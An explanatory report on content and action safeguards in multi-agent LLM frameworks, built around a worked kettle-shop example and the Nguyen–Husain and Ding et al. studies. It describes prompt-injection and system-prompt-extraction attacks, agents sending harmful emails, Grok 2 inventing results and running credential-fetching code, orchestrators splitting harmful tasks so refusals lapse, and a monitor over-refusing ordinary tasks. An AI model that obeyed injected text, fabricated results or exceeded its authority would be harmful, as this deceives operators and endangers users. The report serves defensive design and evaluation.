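# Missing content safeguards in multi-agent LLM frameworks, weak models as agents, and the guardrails proposed

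## What a multi-agent framework does and where a safeguard can sit

A multi-agent framework is a software library for building programs in which several language models work together on one task. Well-known examples are CrewAI, LangChain's LangGraph and Microsoft's AutoGen, which Microsoft has since followed with Agent Framework. A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. A framework lets that output start a web search, change a database record, send an email or call another model.

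These systems sometimes produce unwanted text, such as abuse, private data or invented facts, or do things nobody asked for. The frameworks mostly leave prevention to the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, or the developer who builds the application. Microsoft, for example, tells developers who use Agent Framework that they are responsible for content filters and other safety systems. The protection in a finished system therefore depends on which safeguards each party has added and where.

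### What the framework adds to a model

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so its output can trigger actions. In a multi-agent system, several agents pass messages or tasks to one another to produce one result.

The developer writes plain-language instructions that give an agent its role, and the framework includes them in every call to the model. In CrewAI's *Hierarchical Process*, the sample agents are a researcher and a writer, each with a role, a goal and a short "backstory". Such a role is only text. If a research agent cannot send email, it is because the developer gave it no email tool.

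A tool is a function in ordinary code. To call it, the model produces structured text that names the function and its inputs. The framework then runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides tools into three types: data tools, which fetch information (a web search, a customer database); action tools, which change something (sending an email, updating a record); and other agents, which one agent can call as if they were functions.

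The message loop connects these parts. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes how the software calls the current agent's model and inspects the output. If the output contains tool calls, the software runs them and repeats the loop. If the agent has handed the task to another agent, the software switches to that agent and repeats the loop. The run ends when the model gives a final answer with no tool calls left to run, or when an error or a limit on the number of turns stops it.

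Memory is necessary because a model retains nothing from one call to the next. The application, the developer's database or the model company's servers may store the conversation and supply it again on the next call. If a false statement gets into the stored history, the model receives it again with the rest.

Finally, an orchestrator decides which agent acts next. It can be code or an agent, and CrewAI's *Processes* describes both arrangements. In a sequential process, tasks run in a fixed order and the output of one becomes context for the next. In a hierarchical process, a manager agent assigns the tasks and reviews the results. Misleading text can lead a manager agent to choose badly because it bases its choices on text, whereas fixed code keeps the same order whatever the messages contain.

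### One request, step by step

An online shop that sells kitchen appliances might answer its customers with three agents. The manager agent receives the customer's message and can call the other two. The research agent has a web search tool. The support agent writes the reply and has a tool that sends email.

A customer writes that the kettle she bought in March no longer heats. She asks whether the maker has recalled it and what she should do.

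1. The framework calls the manager's model with the manager's instructions and the customer's message. The model's output is a tool call: ask the research agent about recalls and known faults of this kettle.
2. The framework starts the research agent with that question. The agent does not see the customer's message unless the manager has copied it in. Its model asks for a web search, and the framework runs the search and returns the text of two pages. One is a notice from the maker, with no mention of a recall. The other is a forum post in which an anonymous owner recommends bridging the thermal fuse, the part that cuts the power when a kettle overheats, with a piece of wire.
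3. The research agent's model sums up: there is no recall, and the maker advises owners to bridge the fuse. The second half is false, since the model has attributed the forum post to the maker. The framework passes this summary to the manager.
4. The manager's model calls the support agent with the summary and the customer's message. The support agent's model writes a friendly email that repeats the advice, and asks for the email tool.
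5. The framework runs the tool and the email leaves. The support agent reports that it has sent the reply, and the manager ends the run with a line for the shop's log: "Reply sent."

One email therefore takes seven model calls, three by the manager and two by each of the others. That is normal for this design. LangChain's *Multi-agent* counts four calls even when a single subagent handles a request to buy a coffee. LangChain also regards the choice of what each agent sees as the centre of multi-agent design, and in the kettle case that choice affects safety. In LangChain's sample code for a research subagent, the main agent receives only the subagent's last message. If the shop's developer does the same, the manager and the support agent never see the forum post and cannot tell that the advice came from a stranger.

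### Content and action

Undesirable content is output the operator does not want: hateful, violent, self-harm-related, criminal, private or fabricated material. A harmful action changes something outside the conversation. Either can occur without the other. If the support agent writes an insulting draft and then discards it, it has produced undesirable content but changed nothing outside the conversation. Refunding £500 to the wrong account is a harmful action, even though the tool call contains only an account number and an amount.

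The kettle email is both. Its text contains a fabricated and dangerous claim, and sending it is an action the shop cannot undo. Posting on social media or publishing a web page also combines text with an action.

Sending an email can also be harmful when its content is not. *TrinityGuard* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists a risk called excessive agency, in which an agent exceeds its authority, for instance by sending emails or making purchases when its task was only to provide information. Even a polite and accurate email can fall under that heading, and a check on content alone would let it through. An email tool therefore needs both a content check and a permission check, since the fuse advice would get through if the only test were whether the support agent is allowed to send email.

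### Five places for a safeguard

A safeguard is anything that prevents or stops undesirable content or actions, wherever it sits. Guardrail is a narrower term. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an algorithm that takes in objects such as a model's input and output and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce a risk. A guardrail therefore sits outside the acting model, so a model's trained habit of refusing is a safeguard but not a guardrail.

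**The model's training** teaches it to decline some requests. This is the innermost protection, and the company that trained the model controls it. The shop can pick a different model, but it usually has little say in what a given model declines. In each call, the model has only the context that the framework includes. In step 4, that context shows a worried customer and a research summary that cites the maker, so the model has little reason to refuse.

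How much a model refuses also depends on which stages of training it has gone through. Dong and colleagues describe pre-training on very large amounts of text, followed by instruction tuning, which teaches the model to follow requests, and alignment tuning, which fits its answers to human values. Many engineers use "base model" for a model that has only been pre-trained. Such a model continues a text rather than answering a question, and it has not been trained to refuse. In writing about agents, "base model" means the model an agent runs on, which has normally gone through all the stages. From here on, the term has this second meaning unless otherwise noted.

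**The host's filter.** The host is the company on whose servers the model runs. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the Azure cloud passes a model's input and output through content classifiers, which are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a fixed list of categories, mainly hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. When the filter blocks an input, the application gets an error. When it blocks an output, the application normally gets an empty answer with a marker that gives the reason, and the developer has to decide what the other agents should do without that answer. If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only sign of this is a note in the response.

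Microsoft sets the filter's default strictness, and the customer can change it for each deployed model. A shop that runs an open model on its own machines has no host and no such filter. When a host provides the filter, it covers all seven calls in the kettle case, including the internal ones, because each call goes to the host. Microsoft is also previewing two more checkpoints, for agents only, which cover the tool call that an agent proposes and the material that the tool returns. The fuse advice would probably still get past the main filter, since a wrong repair tip belongs to none of the four categories. Microsoft offers an optional check of whether an answer agrees with its source documents, but the developer has to supply those documents, and by step 4 the forum post is no longer there to compare.

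A framework offers hooks, which are points where a developer can attach a check. A hook does nothing until a check is attached. LangChain's *Guardrails* lists hooks before an agent starts, after it finishes, and around each model call and tool call. The check can be a rule, such as a list of banned words, or another model. A rule is fast and predictable but misses subtler cases. A model catches more of them but is slower and more expensive. The framework determines which hooks exist and when they fire, and the developer decides what to attach.

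In principle, a framework can expose everything it carries, including messages between agents that no customer sees, but a particular hook may expose much less. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that in the company's library for building agents, input checks run only for the first agent in the chain, output checks run only for the agent that produces the final output, and tool checks run only on the tools to which the developer has attached them. In the kettle example, the input check receives a harmless question and the output check receives "Reply sent," while the dangerous sentence is sent in a tool call between the two. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

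A developer can make an input check finish before the agent starts, or run the two together to save time. If they run together, the agent may already have done some work by the time the check flags a problem.

**The application's code.** The shop has its own code outside the framework: the web form, the order database and the function that sends the email. This code can use facts that may never reach a model, such as the address on the order or the number of emails sent in the past hour. It can block emails to any other address and refunds above a limit, regardless of what a prompt says. OpenAI recommends combining guardrails with ordinary measures like these, including authentication and strict access controls. But such code cannot assess what an email's text means, so it would still send the fuse advice if the address matched the order.

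The operator chooses the **human reviewer**, what they review and what they see on screen. In LangChain's example, sending an email and deleting a database require approval, but searching does not. In OpenAI's version, the run pauses at the tool call, keeps its state and resumes once the application passes on a decision. OpenAI's practical guide recommends involving a person when an agent keeps failing at a task or an action is sensitive, irreversible or costly.

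A reviewer who knows about kettles would stop the email at once, but one who doesn't may well approve it if they see only the draft and not the forum post. Reviewing a thousand emails a day at one minute each would also take nearly seventeen hours of labour.

### Four measures

Tests of these safeguards mostly report one or more of four figures. All are percentages, but they count different things.

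The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a system declines. If testers ask the shop's system 40 times for something harmful, such as a threatening letter to a neighbour, and it declines 30 times, the refusal rate is 75 percent. With several agents, the rate depends on which agent's response the tester checks, since the manager may accept a request that the support agent then declines.

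The attack success rate is the share of adversarial test cases in which the attacker achieves the aim. A common attack on agents is prompt injection, in which text from a user, a document, a tool or another agent makes a model follow instructions it should not follow. If testers prepare 50 web pages with a hidden instruction to put a link to a fake repair service into an email reply, and the link appears in 8 of the emails sent, the attack success rate is 16 percent. A lower rate is better, but a model can get one by being less capable rather than more careful. In some of the other 42 cases, the agent may have tried to obey the instruction and garbled the link.

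The pass rate is the share of safety test cases in which no violation is found. Wang and colleagues use a second language model as the judge, so the figure also depends on how good that judge is. For risks that concern single agents, they average the pass rate over all agents, which can obscure a weak one. If each of the shop's agents faces 20 cases, and the manager passes 19, the research agent 18 and the support agent 8, the average is 75 percent, even though the support agent, which has the email tool, passes only 40 percent.

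Utility is the success rate on ordinary, harmless tasks. Testers use it to measure how much a guardrail interferes with those tasks, because a system that did nothing would score well on the other three figures. A system that declined every message, for example, would have a perfect refusal rate but would never help a customer. Suppose the shop's system handles 180 of 200 harmless requests correctly without a guardrail and 168 with one. The guardrail has lowered utility from 90 to 84 percent.

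## What the frameworks' own documents promise and what is on by default

Multi-agent frameworks largely lack built-in safeguards against undesirable content. Neither Microsoft's Agent Framework nor OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, checks text for abuse, private data or invented facts unless a developer adds a check. Both have some other protections. Some companies that host agents turn on content filters by default, so whether a finished system has a filter can depend on where it runs as well as on the framework.

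### Microsoft's AutoGen and Agent Framework

AutoGen's *Responsible AI FAQs* describes AutoGen as experimental and says it addresses the limitations of language models by connecting them with people, tools and other agents. The open-source community now manages AutoGen, whose introduction directs anyone starting a new project to Agent Framework.

Microsoft announced several responsible-AI features with the first public preview of Agent Framework, but it built them into Azure AI Foundry, its platform for hosting models and agents. A developer who runs the framework elsewhere, with a model from another company, does not get them automatically.

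Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency FAQs* describe Agent Framework as a development tool rather than a finished AI system. Microsoft tests whether the components work, whether they work together in multi-agent scenarios, and whether the .NET and Python versions behave alike. It says safety depends on the model provider and the application, so developers should do their own safety testing.

Microsoft also tells developers to add content moderation, "safety metaprompts" (standing instructions about what the model must avoid) or both, as they would when using a model directly. That comparison understates the work, because a developer who uses a model directly has one input and one output to check. The kettle request in the previous section took seven model calls, and the customer did not see most of the text, which passed between agents.

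Microsoft also suggests that "one can easily add a dedicated agent to play the role of safeguard". The developer still has to decide which messages that agent reads and whether its verdict can stop the run. In the kettle case, a safeguard agent that read only the draft email would see advice attributed to the maker and have no more reason to flag it than the support agent had.

Microsoft states in the same FAQs that Agent Framework prioritises human involvement. But according to its safety guidance, all of an agent's tools run without user approval unless the developer requires it, so the kettle email would go out immediately. Microsoft advises developers to require approval for tools that send messages, make purchases or do something irreversible.

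Agent Framework does have a few protective defaults. Every message to a model carries a role, and the model gives the most weight to messages in the system role, which is meant for the developer's instructions. If a developer passes in text without a role, the framework treats it as coming from a user, so a customer's message doesn't accidentally gain the authority of the developer's instructions. The framework also keeps the full text of conversations out of its logs unless a developer turns that logging on.

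Neither default concerns what a message means, and even the handling of roles has gaps. Add-ons that supply stored conversations or retrieved documents can insert messages in any role, including the system role, so Microsoft tells developers to attach only add-ons they trust. Microsoft also sets no limits on message length or the number of requests, because it cannot know what is reasonable for a given application.

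In May 2026, Microsoft added an experimental safeguard called FIDES, which tracks where text came from and how confidential it is. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports for a software project. A stranger files a report with a hidden instruction to open a file of passwords and post its contents publicly. With FIDES turned on, the attack goes as follows:

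1. The tool that fetches the bug report labels its text untrusted and public.
2. The model follows the hidden instruction and opens the password file. FIDES allows this, but the contents carry the label private, so the whole run now counts as private.
3. The model tries to post a comment. The developer has set the comment tool to accept public material only, so the framework blocks the call before the tool runs. The developer can also have it ask a person for approval.

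The block works even if the model doesn't notice the attack, but the developer has to turn FIDES on, label the sources and state what each sensitive tool accepts. FIDES treats a tool without a label as trusted and public. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should treat such tools as untrusted instead, which would make forgetting a label much less dangerous.

FIDES also cannot evaluate content, so an abusive or false comment would pass if the model had read only trusted, public material. Once untrusted text enters a run, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes that text. An email tool that refused untrusted material would therefore block, or send to a person for review, many good replies that an agent wrote after a web search.

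### OpenAI's Agents SDK

Guardrails are optional in OpenAI's library. OpenAI's practical guide shows a working weather agent with a name, a one-sentence instruction and one tool, but no guardrail. The guide also uses "guardrails" for part of what an agent's instructions should contain, but this report does not count written instructions as guardrails because nothing outside the model enforces them.

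Because the library's input and output checks cover only the two ends of a run, tool checks have to cover the middle, and they have gaps of their own. According to OpenAI's Python guide, they apply only to functions that the developer has defined as tools. They do not apply to:

- tools that OpenAI hosts, including web search, file search and its code interpreter
- built-in tools that operate a computer, run commands or edit files
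- handoffs, in which one agent passes the task to another.

A developer can also wrap an agent as a tool for another agent to call, but this wrapper has no direct way to attach tool checks.

In the kettle case, if the research agent used OpenAI's hosted web search, no tool check would run on the forum post it returned. Nor would one run on the false summary if the manager called the research agent through the standard wrapper. The developer can attach a check to the email tool, which is the shop's own function, but that check would need information beyond the draft to catch the error.

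A failed input or output check stops the run with an error, which OpenAI calls a tripwire. The shop's application then has to handle the error and determine what the customer sees. A tool check can allow the call, reject it with a message so the agent can try something else, or stop the run.

By default, an input check runs at the same time as the agent. OpenAI warns in its JavaScript guide that the agent can call tools before the check finishes. A shop, for example, might already have paid out a refund when the input fails the check.

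OpenAI has also published a separate package called Guardrails. The developer writes a configuration file and replaces the ordinary agent with a "GuardrailAgent". The package then checks for prompt injection before and after each tool call, and runs other checks, such as those for personal data, on the agent's input and output. In the 2025 version, if a tool call or its result fails a check, the package by default blocks it but lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. Guardrails is much closer to a ready-made safeguard than the SDK alone, but a developer still has to find it, install it and choose the checks.

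OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automatic reviewer for its actions. OpenAI tells developers that applications built with the Agents SDK do not inherit this reviewer, and that developers should add review and enforcement themselves. A developer who has used Codex might reasonably expect the SDK to include the same protection.

### CrewAI, LangGraph and Google's ADK

CrewAI's before_kickoff hook runs a function of the developer's choice before the agents start work. A community guide on GitHub recommends using it to check requests against a policy, and setting that policy for the whole crew so that it covers every agent. A check at this hook can't catch problems that arise after the agents start. In the kettle case, the check would cover only the customer's harmless question, because the search results and the false summary would not exist yet.

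LangChain's hooks around each model call allow a later check. A hook placed before the manager's second model call could inspect the research summary as it arrived, but it could catch the error only if the developer also gave it access to the forum post.

The hooks alone do not establish whether CrewAI or LangGraph runs any content check in a fresh installation, and the same is unclear for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a code library for building agents. Google's hosted agent builder gives each application default guardrails for the model's input and output. Customers can change these guardrails and choose whether the agent responds to a triggered guardrail by giving a fixed reply, composing a reply from instructions, or handing the conversation to another agent. These defaults belong to the hosted builder and do not establish that ADK has them too.

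The table describes the frameworks as of October 2026, except where it shows another date. "Not confirmed" means the evidence does not establish whether a safeguard is on by default.

| Framework or service | Where checks can go | Content check without any configuration | What the checks cover | What happens on a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Middleware (code that runs around calls), tool approval, FIDES (experimental, since May 2026) | None; Microsoft leaves moderation to the developer | Depends on the check; FIDES covers tool calls | FIDES blocks the call or asks a person |
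| OpenAI Agents SDK | Input, output, the developer's own tools | None | First input, final output, chosen tool calls; no tool checks on handoffs | The run stops; a tool check can instead reject one call |
| OpenAI Guardrails package (2025) | A configuration file | None until the developer installs and configures it | Input, output, tool calls | By default, a tool violation blocks the call or result and the run continues |
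| CrewAI | Before the crew starts, among other places | Not confirmed | At before_kickoff, the starting input | The developer's function decides |
| LangChain/LangGraph | Start and end of an agent's work, each model call, each tool call | Not confirmed | Whatever passes the chosen hook | The developer's check decides |
| Google ADK | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
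| Google's hosted agent builder | Guardrail settings | Yes | Model input and output | Fixed reply, generated reply or handoff |

### Why a hook is not a safeguard

A hook prevents harm only if the developer writes or chooses a check, the check detects the problem, and its result stops the message or action in time. An application can therefore have no protection even when its framework lists many hooks.

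An example in OpenAI's JavaScript guide shows how an attached check can fail. A customer support agent is supposed to turn away requests for help with maths homework. Before the agent answers, a second model decides whether the message is homework, and the program is meant to stop if it is. The printed code reverses this condition and stops the program if the message is *not* homework, so a business that copied it would turn away ordinary support requests and help with homework. The corresponding example in OpenAI's guide to guardrails and human review has the condition right.

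Anyone who ran the faulty example would notice the error immediately, because its test message is an equation and the program reports that the check unexpectedly failed to trigger. But a check for rare events, such as threats of self-harm, could fail in the same way for months without anyone noticing, so a developer needs to test each check with a message it should block and one it should let through.

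### Microsoft's filters now attach to agents as well as models

Microsoft's content filters used to attach only to a model deployment, which is a copy of a model that a customer has set up on Azure. Skytt (2025) asked on Microsoft's support forum how to attach a filter to an agent (*How to enable Content Filters for Azure AI Foundry Agents*). A Microsoft moderator answered on 8 September 2025 that this was impossible and that the filter had to be attached to the deployment.

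One Microsoft customer's custom filter worked on the "Try it out" page but not when an agent called the same model. In December 2025, a moderator from Microsoft's support staff suggested that the older, "classic" version of Foundry might not apply such filters consistently to agents.

The September answer is now out of date. Microsoft now lets customers assign a guardrail directly to an agent, though the feature is still in preview and works only for agents built in Foundry Agent Service, Microsoft's hosted service for agents. If the kettle shop ran AutoGen or Agent Framework on its own servers, it could still use the filter on an Azure model, but not the agent guardrail.

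An agent inherits the guardrail on its model deployment unless it has its own, which replaces the model's guardrail. Suppose the shop's model has a filter for violent content. If a developer gives the agent a guardrail that covers only prompt injection, the agent loses the violence filter. A guardrail that checks the customer's message and the final answer for violence does not check tool calls unless the developer selects them.

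The default is different for hosted agents, which are programs that a developer packages in a container (a bundle of software with everything it needs to run) and Foundry runs. Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* explains that such an agent has no content guardrail if the developer leaves a setting called `rai_config` out of the configuration file. Filters on the model deployment may still check the agent's calls to Azure models, but the agent itself has nothing to screen its incoming prompts and outgoing responses. If the developer includes the setting but names no policy, Microsoft applies its default policy.

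To check which case applies, Microsoft recommends retrieving the agent's stored settings to see whether they name a policy, then sending a prompt that the policy should block. If the guardrail works, Foundry rejects the prompt before the agent runs and returns an error that mentions the content filter.

The test is worthwhile because the settings are easy to misread. Microsoft explains in its overview of guardrails that "Low" flags content of low severity and above, while "High" flags only the most severe content, so "Low" blocks more. Yet Microsoft also describes "Low" as the least restrictive setting and "High" as the most restrictive. A developer who chose "High" for a children's service, expecting the strictest filter, would let mild and moderate content through.

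Some settings have no effect on agents, including the optional check of answers against source documents and spotlighting, which marks outside text so the model can distinguish it from instructions. A developer can include either in a guardrail and assign that guardrail to an agent, but according to the overview, Foundry currently applies these two settings only to models. Microsoft's guided set-up nevertheless turns on spotlighting for agents that call external tools, so a developer who followed it could believe that the agent had this protection.

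### Who should supply the safeguard

There are good reasons to leave content checks out of a framework. Agent Framework works with models from several companies, and only some of those models come with filters. A compulsory filter in the framework would duplicate the work of those filters, though it might be the only protection for the other models. The framework's developers also do not know what each application is for. A crime novelist needs scenes of violence that a homework helper for ten-year-olds should never produce, and a content moderator needs an agent that can read abuse to classify it.

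Checks also take time and money. In Foundry, each checkpoint adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds. If the shop checked the input and output of all seven model calls in the kettle case, the customer would wait another 0.7 to 1.4 seconds. That delay is tolerable for an email but awkward in a spoken conversation. A framework that included a content classifier would have to run it on the developer's machine or send the text to another company. Some customers could not allow medical or legal records to be sent out this way.

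Alternatively, developers can use Microsoft's hosting service, which automatically applies the guardrails they assign to supported agents, so they do not have to build the enforcement themselves. Microsoft also lets organisations require minimum guardrails for all their model deployments. This suits a large company that keeps everything on Azure, but it does less for a small developer who downloads an open model and runs it with CrewAI on a rented server.

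The main argument against leaving safeguards out is that developers often keep whatever they start with. Microsoft advises people to start from its samples to avoid configuration problems, and OpenAI's introductory weather agent has no guardrail. A developer who builds on an example like that has to notice that the guardrail is missing before adding one. Those who know least about safety are the least likely to notice, though the documentation cannot show how many developers do.

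Microsoft writes in *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) that most teams know they need guardrails but far fewer know which ones apply to their agent. Its remedy on Foundry is a questionnaire about the agent's audience, data and use, followed by recommended settings. A framework could present a similar questionnaire when a developer creates a project.

The framework also has better access than the host to what happens between agents. It carries their messages and can record which agent wrote a summary and which documents that agent had read. The host receives separate model calls and may not be able to tell that they belong to one task. If the shop used a different company's model for each agent, no single host would see the whole exchange. The models' own refusals could make up for some of this, but experiments are needed to show how often models still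 refuse inside AutoGen and CrewAI.

Developers' differing needs are a better argument for adjustable default guardrails than for having none. Google's hosted builder starts with guardrails that the customer can change, and a framework could likewise start with an adjustable basic check. If even that would be too expensive or intrusive, the framework could require developers to add a check or explicitly decline one before it runs. That would take the crime novelist a minute, and it would show the developer of the homework helper that there is a decision to make.

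The case for safer defaults is even stronger for actions. A framework can require approval before an agent sends an email or deletes a record, and can treat web pages as untrusted, without a content classifier or a definition of what is offensive. Microsoft already has the approval mechanism and the labels, and could make both stricter by default. This would cause more interruptions, and people who have to approve hundreds of routine emails may stop reading them. Exempting low-risk tools would reduce that problem, but the developer would have to specify which tools are low-risk.

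In June 2026, Microsoft proposed the Agent Control Specification, an open standard that separates safeguards from frameworks. It covers checks at five points: input, model, state (what the system stores as it works), tool use and output. Developers write the rules in a policy file that they can move from one framework to another. Microsoft names CrewAI and IBM among the partners that have endorsed the specification and are building support for it. The standard belongs to a separate toolkit. Siddique, a member of the toolkit's team, says the toolkit works alongside Agent Framework to enforce policies while agents run.

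A shared standard would save developers from rewriting every check when they change frameworks, and it would let a security team review one policy instead of several sets of code. The standard has no separate checkpoint for messages between agents, so developers would have to catch those at one of its five existing checkpoints. Publishing the standard also doesn't change any framework's defaults, because a developer still has to adopt it and write the policy.

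## Whether a model still refuses when a framework runs it

A model that declines a harmful request in a chat window often carries out the same request once it has tools. This happens even without a multi-agent framework, and splitting a task among several agents can make it worse. How much AutoGen or CrewAI contributes is less clear, because the main experiment comparing them is small and gave them differently worded prompts.

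### One university system in two frameworks

In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) built the same system twice, once in AutoGen and once in CrewAI. The system imitates a university's student information service and has seven agents: an orchestrator and six specialists that handle areas such as academic advice, fees and registration. Some specialists can query a database of invented student records, others can search the web, and all seven agents can run Python code in a container.

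The two researchers ran each version with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok 2 and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model received 13 prompts in each framework, for a total of 130 runs. Seven prompts are attempts to make the system reveal its set-up, such as its agents' instructions and tools. Five are attempts to misuse the web, code or database tools, and one is an ordinary request for a student's record. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about hateful or violent text.

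A run counted as a successful attack if the system carried out any part of the instruction, even if something outside the model then blocked it. All other runs counted as rejections. The AutoGen version rejected 34 of 65 prompts (52.3 percent), and the CrewAI version rejected 20 (30.8 percent).

| Model | Rejected in AutoGen (of 13) | Rejected in CrewAI (of 13) | Total (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
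| Nova Pro | 8 | 4 | 12 (46.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 5 | 11 (42.3%) |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 5 | 11 (42.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 10 (38.5%) |
| Grok 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 (38.5%) |

Not all of these rejections were refusals. Some models warned of an attack or cited privacy, but others claimed to lack a tool they had, or passed the task from agent to agent until the run stalled. Stalling was most common with Nova Pro, so confusion may partly explain its first place. Nguyen and Husain do not report how many of the 54 rejections were of each kind.

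Some of the successful attacks are equally doubtful. In CrewAI, Grok 2 twice invented a result instead of acting or refusing. It made up the contents of a nonexistent web page, and it presented a coded version of "Hello world!" as a secret it had found in the system's files. The researchers called this "hallucinated compliance" and counted both runs as successes, although an attacker would have gained nothing from them.

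Invented results are still a problem for the operator. Someone who read only Grok 2's answers would think the system had leaked a secret, and a student with an honest question might also get an invented answer. In another CrewAI run, Grok 2 wrote and ran code to fetch login credentials for a cloud service, and genuine network errors showed that the attempt was real. It failed only because the test system was not running on Google's cloud.

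### Does AutoGen protect better than CrewAI?

Nguyen and Husain infer that AutoGen has stronger built-in protection than CrewAI, and their full list of outcomes gives this some support. With the same model, every prompt that succeeded in AutoGen also succeeded in CrewAI, while 14 succeeded only in CrewAI. Chance alone would rarely produce such a one-sided result.

But only two of the 13 prompts have the same wording in both frameworks, and one of those is the ordinary request for a student's record. In one pair with different wording, the CrewAI prompt is about the orchestrator's tools, while the AutoGen prompt is about another agent's. Twelve of the 14 one-sided results come from prompts whose wording differs, so the wording may have caused some of them.

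Only one attack was worded the same in both frameworks. AutoGen rejected it in two of five runs and CrewAI in one of five. CrewAI's successful attacks include the Grok 2 run with the invented web page. If that run counts as a failed attack, the two frameworks tie.

Grok 2 also accounts for six of AutoGen's 14 additional rejections. Without it, AutoGen rejected 26 of 52 prompts and CrewAI 18 of 52, which reduces the gap from 21.5 to about 15 percentage points. The 65 runs in each framework are not independent, because they repeat the same 13 prompts with five models. A prompt whose wording happens to suit CrewAI can therefore succeed with several models. Each combination ran only once, so it is unknown how often a second attempt would have had a different outcome.

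The request for a student's record is a different problem, because the researchers describe it as legitimate but counted an answer as a successful attack. AutoGen refused it three times and CrewAI twice, and both got credit for refusing. However, leaving this prompt out barely changes the gap (31 of 60 against 18 of 60).

The differences between the models are too small to rank them. Nova Pro differs from the two models in last place by only two runs out of 26. All five models also have newer successors, so a ranking would be a poor guide for anyone choosing a model now.

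Nguyen and Husain partly attribute AutoGen's better result to how its agents hand over work. In their AutoGen version, an agent must call a transfer function to pass the conversation to a specialist, and they regard each transfer as a point where the model can reconsider. In their CrewAI version, the orchestrator assigns subtasks and stays in charge.

Even if this is right, the design at most gives the model more chances to refuse, which is not built-in protection in the usual sense. The transfer function does not inspect anything, and the frameworks' own documents do not show that either framework checks content by default. The results apply only to the two arrangements tested, which did not include CrewAI's sequential process.

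### What a subtask leaves out

Another possible explanation is that the agents in the two versions read different text. In the AutoGen version, a specialist receives the whole conversation. In the CrewAI version, the orchestrator may summarise or reword the request and lose the part that would have made the specialist suspicious, as happened with the forum post in the kettle case.

If this explanation is correct, a developer could give CrewAI much of AutoGen's advantage by adding the user's original message to every subtask. Sharing the entire conversation, however, also exposes every agent to any malicious text in it.

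Nguyen and Husain raise this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis because they did not vary the context separately. It also cannot explain the whole gap. In four of the 14 one-sided results, the CrewAI prompt told the orchestrator not to delegate, so there was no subtask that could lack context. A better test would use one framework and one set of prompts, and change only how much of the conversation the specialist receives.

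Stronger evidence comes from agents that operate a desktop computer. For *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 tasks in which the user's instruction is harmless but carrying it out can cause harm. In one, a teacher asks the agent to copy feedback from a file into a student's essay, but the file contains abuse. In another, a user with an unstable internet connection asks the agent to run the command recommended in an IT email, and the command deletes an important system file.

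The researchers gave these tasks to single models and to three multi-agent systems: CoAct-1, Jedi and Agent-S2. They counted a task as attempted if the agent went ahead without an explicit refusal in at least one of three runs. The open models attempted every task when they worked alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet attempted about three quarters of them, and Claude 4.5 Opus about half.

The multi-agent systems attempted at least 95 percent of the tasks in both of the study's main groups, even when Claude 4.5 Sonnet filled one or both of the main roles. The share of tasks that ended in harm at least once also rose, from 73.0 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet alone to 92.7 percent when it worked inside CoAct-1 under a GPT-5 orchestrator. Some of that rise may come from the higher step limit, which was 25 for CoAct-1 and 15 for Claude alone.

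The user made no harmful request, so an attempt here does not mean that the agent agreed to one. A careful human assistant would also open the feedback file and stop only after reading it. The measure is also strict, since a system that refuses in two runs and goes ahead in the third still counts as having attempted the task. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to ask openly for harm, far fewer attacks succeeded. The 95 percent figure therefore cannot be compared with CrewAI's 30.8 percent rejection rate, which comes mostly from openly hostile prompts.

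CoAct-1 suits a test of the context hypothesis because it divides the work clearly. An orchestrator splits the task into subtasks, and an operator agent clicks and types. When Claude works alone, nearly all its refusals come at the first step, when it sees the user's request. In CoAct-1, only the orchestrator sees the original request, and it made almost all the refusals.

Ding and colleagues then tested whether the splitting itself was to blame:

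1. They chose 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had consistently refused on its own but that CoAct-1, with the same model as operator, had never refused.
2. They gave Claude the original instructions again, without CoAct-1. This time, 27.9 percent of the tasks ended in harm, because its refusals vary from run to run.
3. They replaced each instruction with the orchestrator's subtasks, joined into one text. Harm rose to 79.1 percent.
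4. They asked Claude to work out the user's goal from the subtasks and write it as a single instruction. With these instructions, harm reached 86.1 percent.

Only the text of the task changed between steps 2 and 3, while the model stayed the same, so the orchestrator's rewriting must have caused much of the difference. Claude also saw all the subtasks at once, so seeing only one piece at a time was not the main problem. The rewriting had removed something that Claude could not reconstruct. But the researchers chose tasks on which the two arrangements had differed most, so the effect across all 300 tasks is probably smaller.

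Larger subtasks increased refusals somewhat. On 80 tasks, the researchers varied how many steps the operator could take for each subtask. The orchestrator refused five tasks when the limit was two steps and 15 when the limit was 20, enough steps for the whole task. To write one large subtask, the orchestrator has to spell out the whole plan, including the dangerous part, while a small subtask may be only an instruction to type a username.

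With large subtasks, the orchestrator sometimes also made a task safe instead of refusing it. One user asked for help with an email about a frozen account that was meant to steal the recovery phrase for a cryptocurrency wallet. The orchestrator told the operator to report the email as phishing and click nothing else in it. Still, most of the 80 tasks went ahead without a refusal even at the highest limit.

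Safety instructions only partly reduced harm. Ding and colleagues tried them on 50 tasks that Claude 4.5 Opus had got wrong in every run. The share that ended in harm fell from 100 to 50 percent for Opus, but only from 98 to 84 percent for Sonnet. A separate monitoring system reduced that share from 100 to 24 percent for one open model. But in another test, the same monitor refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks, so few people would tolerate it in daily use.

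### The same model in chat and with tools

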